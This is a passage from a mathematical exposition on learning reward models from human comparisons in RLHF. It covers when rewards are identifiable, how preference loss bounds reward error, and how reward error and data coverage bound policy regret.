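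Ford's condition is stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph. Suppose A beats B in seven comparisons out of ten, B beats C in all ten, and nobody compares A with C. The graph is connected, but C never wins, so we can always improve the fit by lowering C's reward. The estimated gap between A and B still converges to log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. If C had won three of its ten comparisons, its estimated reward would be 0.85 below B's.

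As comparisons accumulate on every link of a connected graph, the weaker response on each link eventually wins at least once, and then Ford's condition holds. A 95% chance of at least one such win on a given link requires about ten comparisons if the gap is 1 and about 450 if it is 5.

Data for language models usually violate the condition when each response has a separate reward. If one person compares two responses once, the winner has won every comparison between them. A full ranking also violates the condition, because the top response beats all the others. Zhu and colleagues describe how InstructGPT's training splits each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. A ranking of four responses therefore gives six comparisons, and the top response wins all three that include it.

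One remedy is to limit the size of the reward. Zhu and colleagues require the parameter vector to have length at most B, so a best fit always exists. In the example where A wins all ten comparisons, with one parameter for each response, the fitted gap is as large as the limit allows, which is √2 × B, or 2.8 for B = 2 and 14.1 for B = 10. We can infer from the comparisons that A should be ahead, but the size of its lead depends on our choice of B.

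### What a linear reward fills in

A more useful remedy is to let responses share parameters. In a linear model, each response y to prompt x has d numerical features, φ(x, y), and its reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), with unknown weights θ. The difference in reward between responses y and y′ is then θ · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)), so each comparison gives information about θ along one direction, the difference between the two feature vectors.

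If we change θ by a vector v perpendicular to every observed feature difference, all the choice probabilities in the data stay the same. The data therefore determine the gap between two responses exactly when their feature difference is a linear combination of the observed ones. This can hold even if no comparison or chain of comparisons links the two responses. The case without shared parameters is the special case where every response has its own feature. A chain from A to C then expresses e_A − e_C as a sum of observed differences.

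In the example where A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, suppose people never compare C with anything. If every response has its own reward, C's reward could be anything. If the reward is instead θ times a single feature with values 2, 1 and 0, the comparisons between A and B are enough. People prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, so θ × (2 − 1) = 1, which gives θ = 1 and a reward of 0 for C.

**The conclusion about C depends entirely on the linear assumption.** Suppose that people like C best, for a reason the feature doesn't measure, and that the true rewards are 2, 1 and 3. People's choices between A and B are the same as before, so the fit still gives 2, 1 and 0, and the excess preference loss on these data is zero. But the learned reward for C is too low by 3, and the policy that maximises the learned reward chooses A, with a regret of 1. If C's true reward were 100, the same data would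 lead to an error of 100 and a regret of 98.

Comparing C with the others would reveal the problem. If all three pairs were equally common, the best linear fit would have θ ≈ −0.43 and a loss of 0.651, whereas a model with a separate reward for each response would reach 0.510. Even with unlimited data, the linear fit would correctly rank C first but wrongly rank B above A.

With several features, comparisons can leave some weights undetermined, and this is easy to overlook. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the comparison determines the second weight and leaves the first free. The first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it doesn't affect which of these two responses is better. But if the policy can also give a response with features (0, 0), how that response ranks against the other two depends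 on the first weight.

The training method then determines whatever the comparisons leave open. In a linear model, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the observed feature differences, so plain gradient descent moves θ only within the span of those differences. Suppose one feature counts invented citations, and the two responses in every compared pair contain the same number. The weight on that feature then stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the learned reward does not depend on the number of invented citations, even if people care about it.

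Sharing parameters doesn't guarantee a finite best fit either. If the feature differences in the data are linearly independent, some θ puts every winner exactly one unit ahead, and scaling up that θ always lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues list feature counts for several language models, from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3, with 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. With 4,096 features, we could typically fit 4,000 comparisons perfectly even if people had chosen by tossing a coin. The reward we get again depends on limits on the size of θ or on early stopping.

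In practice the features are not fixed. A reward model usually applies a single linear layer to a language model's internal representation, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Training normally adjusts the representation too, and the representation can pick up misleading features such as length. The linear analysis is therefore exact only for the last layer.

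### Nearby responses

We can also assume something much weaker than a linear form, namely that similar responses have similar rewards. A reward r is L-Lipschitz if

|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ L × distance(y, y′)

for all responses y and y′. The number L limits how steeply the reward can change. This requires a distance between responses, for example the ordinary distance between their features.

Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) be the error of the learned reward, after we have shifted r̂ by a constant to match r* as closely as possible. Suppose y₀ is a response that the data cover and y is an uncovered response within distance ρ of it. If both rewards are L-Lipschitz, then moving from y₀ to y changes each by at most Lρ, and in the worst case they change in opposite directions. So

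|e(y)| ≤ |e(y₀)| + 2Lρ.

If L = 1, the error at y₀ is 0.02 and ρ is 0.05, the error at y is at most 0.12. Both rewards must satisfy the condition. We can check or restrict how steep r̂ is, because it is the model we learned. For r* we can only assume a value of L. The data may contradict that assumption if two nearby responses have very different rewards, but they can't confirm it for responses that nobody has compared.

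Continuity also connects the average error with the largest error. Training controls an average, which can be small even when the error on a few responses is huge. But if the error can't change steeply, a large error at one response means fairly large errors at all nearby responses, and these raise the average.

Suppose responses are points on the interval from 0 to 1, the data cover it uniformly, and L = 1. The error can then change by at most 2 per unit of distance. If its largest size is M, at a point t₀, then |e(t)| is at least M − 2|t − t₀| nearby. The average is lowest if t₀ is at an end of the interval, because only one side of the peak then counts. Writing ε for the root-mean-square error, we get

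ε² ≥ ∫₀^(M/2) (M − 2t)² dt = M³/6,

and therefore M ≤ (6ε²)^(1/3). For ε = 0.01, the largest possible error is about 0.084, more than eight times the average but still small.

The data must be dense enough at the peak. If they are only a hundredth as dense there, the right-hand side shrinks to M³/600 and the largest possible error for the same ε rises to about 0.39. If the region has no data, only the bound 2Lρ from its edge remains. The coverage coefficient, which matters for policy regret, measures this kind of mismatch.

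In d dimensions, the narrowest possible peak is a cone of height M and radius M/(2L). Its volume is proportional to (M/L)^d and the squared error inside it is of order M², so ε² must be at least a constant times M²(M/L)^d. Solving for M gives

M ≤ constant × L^(d/(d+2)) × ε^(2/(d+2)).

The exponent 2/(d+2) approaches zero as d grows, so when d is large, even a tiny average error gives only a weak bound on the largest error. The table omits the constant and sets L = 1.

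| Dimension d | Largest error if ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a largest error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.000001 |
| 768 | 0.99 | 10⁻³⁸⁵ |

The constant makes the error larger. With a peak in a corner of the ten-dimensional unit cube and the ordinary distance, the full calculation gives a largest error of about 1.9 instead of 0.46. Covering the space closely also requires many more responses as the dimension grows. To have a covered response within 0.05 of every point, we need ten responses in one dimension and at least four trillion in ten dimensions.

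Text has far more than ten features, although their number somewhat overstates the difficulty. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If the policy stays on that surface, the difficulty depends on the surface's dimension instead. But training a policy to maximise r̂ does not in itself keep it there.

A more basic problem is that the true reward of a text can change abruptly. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and one may be good advice and the other dangerous. If we measure distance in characters, L must be at least as large as the difference in reward between them. For a response that differs from the nearest covered one by twenty characters, the bound then allows an additional error forty times that difference.

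Measuring distance between features instead may separate the two doses better. But if two responses have the same features and different true rewards, r* is not Lipschitz in the features for any finite L. Assuming that r* is Lipschitz in the features therefore means assuming that the features capture everything people care about.

### From finitely many choices to one preference

Economists have studied a similar problem without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or any other known pattern in people's mistakes. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019), an experimenter offers a subject a series of pairs of options, and the subject always picks an option at least as good as the other. After each choice, the experimenter selects a preference that explains all the choices so far. The question is whether these preferences must approach the subject's own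 as the choices accumulate.

They need not, even if every preference is continuous. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the subject always prefers the larger number. The experimenter offers more and more of these numbers, eventually coming arbitrarily close to every point of the interval, but never offers 0. For each whole number k ≥ 2, let u_k be a reward that falls linearly from 1 at the point 0 to 0 at the point 1/k, then rises linearly to 1 at the point 1.

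After any finite number of choices, we can pick k so large that 1/k is below every number offered so far. u_k is increasing over those numbers, so it fits every choice perfectly. But it rates 0, the subject's worst option, as highly as 1, so a policy that maximises u_k could choose 0 every time. More choices will rule out this k, but a larger k will fit them too.

The problem would disappear if the experimenter could see the choices from all pairs in a dense set of options, meaning a set that comes arbitrarily close to every option. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) proves that two continuous preferences must be identical if they agree on all those pairs, provided the options form a connected space. A connected space is one that doesn't fall into separate pieces, and this condition is unrelated to the links between compared responses. In the example, no single u_k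 fits all the choices, but after any finite number of choices some u_k still fits, and every u_k makes the same mistake at 0.

The 2019 result avoids this by requiring the preferences that the experimenter may select to be locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options x' and y', arbitrarily close to x and y, such that x' is strictly better than y'. This rules out whole regions of indifference. The class of allowed preferences must also be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. The preferences given by u_k are all locally strict, but in their limit 0 is as good as every other number. No number near 0 is strictly better than a number near 1, so the limit is not locally strict, and the class of all locally strict preferences is not closed.

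The experiments must also use a dense set of options and eventually compare every pair of them. Under these conditions, and a technical one on the space of options, all sequences of preferences that explain the choices observed so far converge to the same preference. This limit is the subject's own preference if that preference is in the class.

For each n, the proof takes the set of preferences in the class that explain the first n choices. These sets shrink as n grows, and because they are closed subsets of a compact space, at least one preference belongs to all of them. Suppose two different preferences did. Since both are continuous and locally strict, there would be two small regions of options where one preference ranks every option in the first strictly above every option in the second, and the other does the reverse. The experiment eventually compares an option from each region, and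 at most one of the two preferences can explain that choice.

Comparing every pair is a much stronger requirement than linking the options in a chain. Choices without noise reveal only an order, so if a subject prefers both A and C to B, we don't learn which of A and C they prefer. With Bradley–Terry noise, we could infer this from how often each is chosen over B.

Chambers and colleagues suggest bounding the slope of the reward on both sides to get a closed class. If the options are bundles of goods, each additional unit of any good must raise the reward by at least a and at most b, with a above zero. An upper bound alone would not exclude the example. Dividing u_k by k makes its slope at most 1 everywhere and keeps its values in the same order, so the choices don't change. Under Bradley–Terry noise, this rescaling does change the predicted choices, because the rescaled reward would predict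 choices close to even when people choose less evenly.

The slope bounds also matter because, without them, the limit of perfectly transitive preferences may be intransitive, and no reward function can represent intransitive preferences.

These conditions are much harder to satisfy for text. With goods or money, we know in advance that more is better, and Chambers and colleagues describe such an objective direction of improvement as key to their results in *Recovering Utility*. Language model responses have no such simple quantity, since longer or more detailed answers are not always better.

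Local strictness also fails if we treat texts as separate strings of characters. The condition must hold even when x and y are the same text. If no other text is arbitrarily close to x, it then requires x to be strictly better than itself, which is impossible. The theorem can apply to text only if we place responses in a continuous space of features, and then it requires data from all parts of that space.

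People's mistakes are a smaller obstacle. In a second theorem, the 2019 paper assumes that the experimenter draws options at random from the whole space, that ties have probability zero, and that people choose the better option with probability above one half. This probability may depend on the pair in almost any way, so the theorem covers many patterns of error, including the Bradley–Terry model. The experimenter picks the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest choices, and this estimate converges to the true preference as the data grow.

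Recovering the order is not enough to recover a reward. *Recovering Utility* gives an example in which every fitted utility represents the right preference, but the utilities converge to a constant, which represents complete indifference. For our three responses, the rewards 2/k, 1/k and 0 rank A, B and C correctly for every k, but all three approach 0 as k grows. For choices over money lotteries, Chambers and colleagues fix the utility of the smallest payment at 0 and the largest at 1, and prove that the utilities then converge whenever the preferences do.

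## From preference loss to reward error

No trained reward model matches people's choice probabilities exactly. Suppose one has an excess preference loss of 0.001. To bound the error in its rewards, we first use the loss to bound the error in its predicted probabilities, then use that to bound the error in its reward differences. We lose most of the precision in the second step.

### Excess loss as a distance between probabilities

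Take one pair of responses and call the difference in their rewards the gap. If the true gap is Δ* and the learned gap is Δ̂, people choose the first response with probability p = σ(Δ*), and the reward model predicts q = σ(Δ̂). The average penalty on this pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which we can split into two parts:

penalty = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

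KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

H(p) is the entropy of the choice. It measures how unpredictable people are on this pair and doesn't depend on r̂. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. The true reward predicts q = p on every pair, so its loss is just the average of H(p), and subtracting it leaves

L(r̂) − L(r*) = E[ KL(p‖q) ].

Zhu and colleagues use this decomposition to show that r* minimises the expected loss even if r̂ is nonlinear in its parameters.

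In the example with true rewards 2, 1 and 0, the learned reward 1.4, 1.5, 0 had a loss of 0.570, against 0.510 for the true reward. The three pairs contribute very unequally to the excess:

| Pair | True gap | Learned gap | True probability | Predicted probability | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −0.1 | 0.731 | 0.475 | 0.135 |
| A over C | 2 | 1.4 | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.022 |
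| B over C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.023 |

The average of the last column is 0.060, and three quarters of it comes from the pair that r̂ puts in the wrong order.

### What raw loss and accuracy leave out

Developers can measure the raw loss L(r̂) but not the excess, because they don't know the average of H(p). That average is the loss of a perfect reward, and it varies a great deal between datasets. If every pair has a true gap of 0.2, it is 0.688. If every pair has a true gap of 4, it is 0.090, and a reward that predicts a gap of 1 everywhere has a loss of 0.331. So a reward with large errors on one dataset can have about half the loss of a perfect reward on a dataset with smaller true gaps.

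Agreement between labelers gives a rough estimate of the floor, the lowest expected loss any reward model could have on new comparisons from the same labelers. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If they choose independently and with the same probabilities, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.137. The floor is then about 0.45 if every pair has the same gap, and about 0.38 if labelers toss a coin on some pairs and are unanimous on the rest. This uncertainty of 0.07 is far too large to tell whether the excess is 0.001 or 0.01.

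It is much easier to compare two reward models on the same comparisons. The floor cancels, so the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their excess losses.

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher learned reward. Noise limits accuracy too, so even the true reward in the three-response example reaches only 78.1%. More importantly, accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. The rewards (5, 1, 0) and (0.02, 0.01, 0) also reach 78.1%, although the first makes A's lead over B four times too large and the second makes it a hundred times too small. Their losses are 0.760 and 0.689, respectively.

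A learned reward can also have almost no excess loss and still rank responses in the wrong order. If every pair has a true gap of 0.02 and a learned gap of −0.02, the excess loss is only 0.0002, but r̂ ranks the worse response higher in every pair. The two responses in each pair differ very little in true reward, yet accuracy gives these pairs the same weight as pairs with a gap of 4.

### From probabilities to reward gaps

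Pinsker's inequality turns the excess loss into a bound on the error in the probabilities. For a choice between two responses it states that

KL(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

To prove it, fix p and consider the left side minus the right side as a function of q. The function is zero at q = p, and its derivative is (q − p) × [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4]. Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, the bracket is never negative. The function therefore falls until q = p and rises afterwards, so it is never below zero. Averaging over pairs, we get

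E[(p − q)²] ≤ excess loss / 2.

An excess of 0.001 thus limits the root-mean-square error in the probabilities to 0.022.

We want the error in the gaps, however, and here the shape of the logistic curve matters. Its slope at t is

σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = 1/(2 + e^t + e^(−t)),

which is ¼ at t = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. Suppose that all true and learned gaps lie between −B and B. The slope is then at least

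γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B))

between them. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount rate.) By the mean value theorem, p − q equals the gap error times the slope at some point between Δ* and Δ̂, so the gap error is at most |p − q|/γ. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality gives

E[(Δ̂ − Δ*)²] ≤ excess loss / (2γ²).

For B = 1, γ is 0.197, and an excess loss of 0.001 limits the root-mean-square gap error to 0.11. For B = 4, γ is 0.0177, and the same excess loss limits the error only to 1.27, which is large enough to reverse the order of many pairs.

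The bound for B = 4 is quite loose, and we can improve it by skipping the probabilities. As a function of the learned gap, the penalty has derivative q − p and second derivative σ′(Δ̂), which is at least γ. It therefore exceeds its minimum by at least γ/2 times the squared gap error, so

E[(Δ̂ − Δ*)²] ≤ 2 × excess loss / γ.

Zhu and colleagues use this curvature argument for linear rewards. It bounds the root-mean-square error by 0.10 for B = 1 and 0.34 for B = 4. The bound can't be tightened much, since a pair with a true gap of 4 and a learned gap of 3.68, an error of 0.32, has an excess loss of 0.001.

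For the three responses, r̂ puts A first if the loss is close enough to 0.510. With gaps between −2 and 2, the improved bound guarantees this for any loss below 0.527. Direct calculation shows that any loss below 0.559 is enough.

These are errors in gaps, but we want the error in the reward. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the mean squared gap error for a given prompt is twice the variance of r̂ − r*. So once we remove the harmless constant for each prompt, the root-mean-square error of the reward is the root-mean-square gap error divided by √2.

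### Near-certain choices

The slope appears in the bound because near-certain choices contain little information about the size of the gap. In each row below, the learned gap is too small by one unit.

| True gap | Learned gap | True probability | Predicted probability | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.012 |
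| 8 | 7 | 0.9997 | 0.9991 | 0.0002 |

The same error affects the loss roughly 460 times as much in the first row as in the last. We would need to compare a single pair about 400 times to estimate a gap of 0 with a standard error of 0.1, about 5,700 times for a gap of 4, and about 300,000 times for a gap of 8.

Without the assumption about B, there is therefore no bound. For example, if the learned gap is 10, the excess loss is below 0.00005 whether the true gap is 10 or 1,000. As with the Lipschitz constant, we can only assume a limit for r*. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every gap is between −1 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people then choose the better response at most 73.1% of the time, even if the other is as bad as possible.

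Longer trajectories make the problem worse. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies comparisons of trajectories with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so returns range from 0 to H. Its guarantee for learning from comparisons contains constants that depend on the choice model over this range, and the paper treats that model as fixed. If each unit of return multiplies the odds of being chosen by e, the slope of the choice probability at the largest possible difference in return is 0.0066 for H = 5 and 0.000045 for H = 10. The constants can therefore matter more than the rest of the bound, unless people become less sensitive to each unit of return as trajectories get longer.

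A different loss can have better curvature. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses methods that fit a policy directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model. One such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the logistic loss. A variant called IPO uses a squared loss, which has the same curvature everywhere and is smallest when the margin in favour of the chosen response equals a fixed value τ. IPO did better than DPO on a summarization task, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the curvature.

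This does not solve the shortage of information. The squared loss is smallest at a gap of τ(2p − 1), not at the log odds. True gaps of 4 and 8 become 0.964τ and 0.999τ, so we get a stable estimate of a quantity that hardly distinguishes them.

### A limited number of comparisons

If the reward model has d free parameters and can represent r*, fitting it to n comparisons by maximum likelihood gives an expected excess loss of about d/(2n) on new comparisons. This is a standard large-sample result. Reducing the excess loss to 0.001 therefore takes about 500 comparisons per parameter, or about two million for a linear reward with 4,096 features. On the training comparisons, the fitted reward's loss is no higher than that of r*, because the fit minimises that loss.

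Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for linear rewards that holds at any n. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, θ* the true ones, and Σ the average over the data of (φ − φ′)(φ − φ′)ᵀ, where φ and φ′ are the feature vectors of the two responses. We write W for the maximum length of θ, since B already stands for the largest gap. Their Lemma 3.1 states that, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

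‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λW² ).

C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The first term under the root grows with the number of features d and the required confidence, and falls with n. If features have length at most L, no gap exceeds 2LW, so γ is the slope at B = 2LW. (The printed lemma has LW in the exponents, but the proof uses 2LW.) Going from B = 1 to B = 4 makes γ eleven times smaller, so guaranteeing the same error through this bound takes about 124 times as many comparisons. The bound is too pessimistic for large n, because the large-sample result and the curvature bound together give a mean squared gap error of about d/(γn), with one factor of γ instead of two.

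The norm on the left determines what the lemma is worth. For a vector v,

‖v‖²_(Σ+λI) = vᵀΣv + λ|v|².

With v = θ̂ − θ*, the first part is again the mean squared gap error over the compared pairs. The second part adds a little weight in every direction of feature space. If v points in a direction in which no compared pair differs, then vᵀΣv = 0, and the lemma only limits |v| to roughly a multiple of W, which we already knew.

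The proof compares the losses of θ̂ and θ* on the training data. Since θ̂ minimises the loss, its loss is no higher than that of θ*. By the curvature argument, its loss is also at least the loss of θ*, plus the gradient at θ* times v, plus γ/2 times vᵀΣv. Both can hold only if vᵀΣv is small compared with the gradient. The gradient at θ* is an average of n noise terms with mean zero, and its size in the norm that matches Σ is about √(d/n). Dividing by γ gives the first term of the bound.

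### Beyond linear rewards

For nonlinear reward models, such as neural networks, Zhu and colleagues could only prove a bound with an extra term that doesn't shrink as n grows. This term comes from the second derivative of the loss, which for these models contains the second derivative of each learned gap, multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the observed choice. They bound this product by a constant and leave improving the bound as an open question.

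Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove the extra term. At the true parameters, the difference between prediction and choice has mean zero, so the troublesome terms largely cancel when averaged over many comparisons. The parameter error then goes to zero at a rate of about √(d/n), and the theorem does not limit the complexity of the reward class, such as the number of candidate functions. It requires that the class contain r* and that the reward have bounded and smooth derivatives in its parameters. In the nonlinear case, it also requires that n be large and that the parameters stay in a small enough region.

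The theorem also puts a condition on the data. Each comparison's gap has a gradient with respect to the parameters, and the matrix formed from these gradients in the same way as Σ must have a positive smallest eigenvalue. With n comparisons, this matrix has rank at most n, so the condition fails whenever the model has more parameters than there are comparisons. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a large network with every weight free.

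Chen and colleagues also claim an improvement for linear rewards, arguing that the λW² term in the older bound doesn't vanish as n grows. This is true if λ is fixed, but Zhu and colleagues shrink λ in proportion to 1/n, so the whole bound goes to zero.

The eigenvalue is a useful guide for collecting data. In a simulated running task, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with 84 parameters on 100 comparisons, then added 50 more samples. Adding random samples increased the correlation between learned and true reward from 0.57 to 0.68. When they instead chose samples to raise the smallest eigenvalue, the correlation reached 0.99.

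### Fitting ratings or their differences

When people or programs give each response a numerical rating, we can fit r̂ to the ratings themselves, with a pointwise loss, or to the differences between ratings for the same prompt, with a pairwise loss. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (September 2026) compare the two for squared losses. Their data contain Nx prompts with Na rated responses each, for a total of N = Nx × Na ratings. They assume that the true reward is f*(x, y) + b*(x), where f* is one of the candidate functions and b* can be any function of the prompt.

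The shift b* is harmless to a policy but can badly distort a pointwise fit. Suppose r̂ is a constant plus a weight times one feature. For the first prompt, the responses have features 0 and 1 and ratings 10 and 11. For the second, they have features 2 and 3 and ratings 0 and 1. Within each prompt, one more unit of the feature adds one point, so the pairwise fit gives a weight of 1. The pointwise fit gives −3.8 because the prompt with the larger features has lower ratings. With this negative weight, it ranks the worse response first for both prompts.

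Their theorem for finite classes bounds the mean squared error after subtracting each prompt's average, which is half the mean squared gap error for two independent responses. With M candidate functions, and up to constant factors, the bounds are

pointwise: 2ε + [ (F² + FR)/Nx + s²/N ] log(M/δ),

pairwise: [ F²/Nx + (s² + FR)/N ] log(M/δ).

F is the largest absolute value of any candidate, R is the largest absolute rating, and s² is the variance of the rating noise. The misspecification error ε is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate achieves against the full reward, which includes b*. More data doesn't reduce ε, and the pairwise bound doesn't contain it. The pairwise bound also divides FR by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, which makes that term smaller. This helps most if ratings vary much more between prompts than within them. Both bounds contain the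 term F²/Nx, so even unlimited ratings per prompt don't replace new prompts.

For linear rewards, taking differences still removes the bias from b*, but it can increase variance by discarding information. Lee and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two possible responses, where the only feature is 1 for the first response and 2 for the second. If the second response appears 1% of the time, 98% of random pairs contain the same response twice and give no information about the weight. In a pointwise fit, every rating is informative if the linear model is right. In other examples, the pairwise fit has the smaller variance term because it doesn't have to estimate the weights of features that depend only on the prompt.

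A test with language model responses used ratings from three existing reward models and linear scorers trained on 800 prompts. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, the pairwise fit had lower regret for all three reward models, and with 512 its regret was 9.7% to 24.0% lower.

These results don't carry over directly to human choices, because choices contain no ratings to fit. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on reward differences, so b* does not affect it either. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the logistic loss has a similar trade-off.

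### Pairs that people rarely compare

Every error in this chain of bounds is an average over the pairs in the data, and a small average allows a large error on rare pairs. Suppose one comparison in a thousand pairs a correct answer with a confident wrong one whose true reward is 2 lower. The learned reward can score the wrong answer 1.27 higher, match people's choice probabilities exactly on all other pairs, and have an excess loss of only 0.001. If such pairs make up one in a million and nothing limits the size of r̂, it can score the wrong answer more than 1,000 higher for the same excess loss. The excess loss doesn't include pairs that nobody compares.

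## From reward error to policy regret

A large error on rare pairs does harm only if training leads the policy to the affected responses. To measure the harm, let e = r̂ − r* be the error of the learned reward and Ĵ(π) the expected return of a policy π under r̂. As before, J(π) is the expected return under r*. Let π* be the best policy under r* and π̂ a policy that maximises Ĵ.

### Underrating the best, overrating the chosen

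If we add and subtract Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂), the regret splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which r̂ underrates the best policy, and the third is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy scores higher than π̂ under r̂. Dropping it leaves

Regret(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e],

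where the subscript names the policy whose outcomes we average over. Zhu and colleagues split the regret of a pessimistic policy in the same way. If training stops short of the maximum of Ĵ, we have to add the shortfall to the right-hand side.

In the example with true rewards 2, 1 and 0, the learned rewards 1.4, 1.5 and 0 are 0.6 too low for A and 0.5 too high for B, so the bound is 1.1. The regret is 1. The difference of 0.1 comes from the middle bracket, the amount by which r̂ is higher for B than for A.

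Overrating the chosen policy π̂ is usually a greater danger than underrating π*. The choice of π* doesn't depend on r̂, so r̂ may overrate or underrate it. Training selects π̂ because r̂ scores it highly, which favours responses with positive errors. Suppose a million responses are each worth 0, and r̂ gives each an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The highest-scoring response then has an error of about 0.49 on average. If we added a response worth 0.4, with the same kind of error, r̂ would usually still rank one of the worthless responses first.

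### Two bounds

The simplest bound uses the largest error. If |e| is at most M everywhere, each of the two terms is at most M, so

Regret(π̂) ≤ 2M.

For each prompt, we can first shift r̂ by the constant that makes M smallest, since such constants cancel. The factor of 2 is necessary. If two responses are worth 0.2 and 0 and r̂ gives them 0.099 and 0.101, the largest error is 0.101 and the regret is 0.2, almost twice as large.

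In a task with many steps, e is the error in the return of a whole trajectory, so small errors in each step's reward can add up. If each step's reward is off by up to 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the return can be off by as much as 1, and the regret bound is 2.

Training controls an average error, so a bound in terms of the average is more useful. Let μ be the distribution of responses in the preference data, and let ε be the root-mean-square error of r̂ under μ. To move from an average over the data to an average over a policy's responses, we weight each response by how much more often the policy gives it:

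E_π[e] = E_μ[ (π/μ) e ].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-squares. Define the coverage coefficient of π as

c(π) = E_μ[ (π/μ)² ].

Applying the inequality to each of the two terms gives

Regret(π̂) ≤ ε ( √c(π*) + √c(π̂) ).

The coefficient is 1 if the policy gives each response as often as it occurs in the data. If the policy always gives the same response, and that response makes up a share s of the data, the coefficient is 1/s. If the policy gives a response that never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless. Applying the inequality once, to the difference between the two policies, improves the bound slightly to ε√(c(π*) + c(π̂)).

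With gaps of at most 1, an excess loss of 0.001 limits the root-mean-square gap error to 0.10, and so the reward error to about 0.07 if the two responses in each pair are independent draws. If the best response makes up half the data, the regret is at most 0.20 when the chosen response makes up the other half, and at most 0.81 when it makes up 1%. At 0.01% the bound is 7.2, which is uninformative because gaps of at most 1 already limit the regret to 1.

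The coefficient c(π*) depends only on the task and the data, so we can try to keep it small by collecting good responses. But c(π̂) depends on the outcome of training, so unless we have some control over training, we have to assume that π̂ gives whichever response is rarest in the data. Pessimistic methods get their guarantee by removing c(π̂) from the bound.

### Coverage relative to a class of rewards

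A measure based on how often each response occurs can be too strict, because when the class of rewards is restricted, data on some responses also gives information about others. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) define a coefficient that accounts for this. For each candidate reward, they take the average error in the reward gap between outcomes from a target policy and outcomes from a reference distribution, then divide it by the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the compared pairs. The coefficient is the largest such ratio in the class, or zero if every ratio is negative. They need the reference distribution because comparisons only reveal differences in reward.

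In the earlier linear example, one feature is 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and people compare only A with B. If the learned weight is off by v, so are the A–B and B–C gaps. With B as the reference, a policy that always gives C therefore has a coefficient of at most 1, even though C never occurs in the data and the policy's coefficient c is infinite.

This only helps if the class contains the true reward. If the class contains every possible function, the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues can be as large as the square root of the largest ratio of the policy's probabilities to the data's, so any improvement on that value comes from restricting the class.

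### The policy can jump, its value can't

The policy that maximises a reward can change completely when the reward hardly changes. If responses A and B have rewards of 1.01 and 1.00, the best policy always answers A, but swapping the two rewards makes it always answer B. A bound on the distance between r̂ and r* therefore guarantees that π̂ resembles π* only when the best response leads by more than the error can reverse.

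The value of the best policy is much more stable. If two rewards differ by at most M for every response, each policy's value differs by at most M between them, and so does the highest achievable value. In the example, the best value is 1.01 both before and after the swap.

This continuity guarantees low regret only near the true reward. For the learned reward 1.4, 1.5, 0, lowering B from 1.5 to 1.3 makes the regret jump from 1 to 0 when r̂ ties two responses with quite different true values. Close to r*, ties occur only between responses that are nearly equally good, so any jump in regret is small.

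### A rare response with a wrong score

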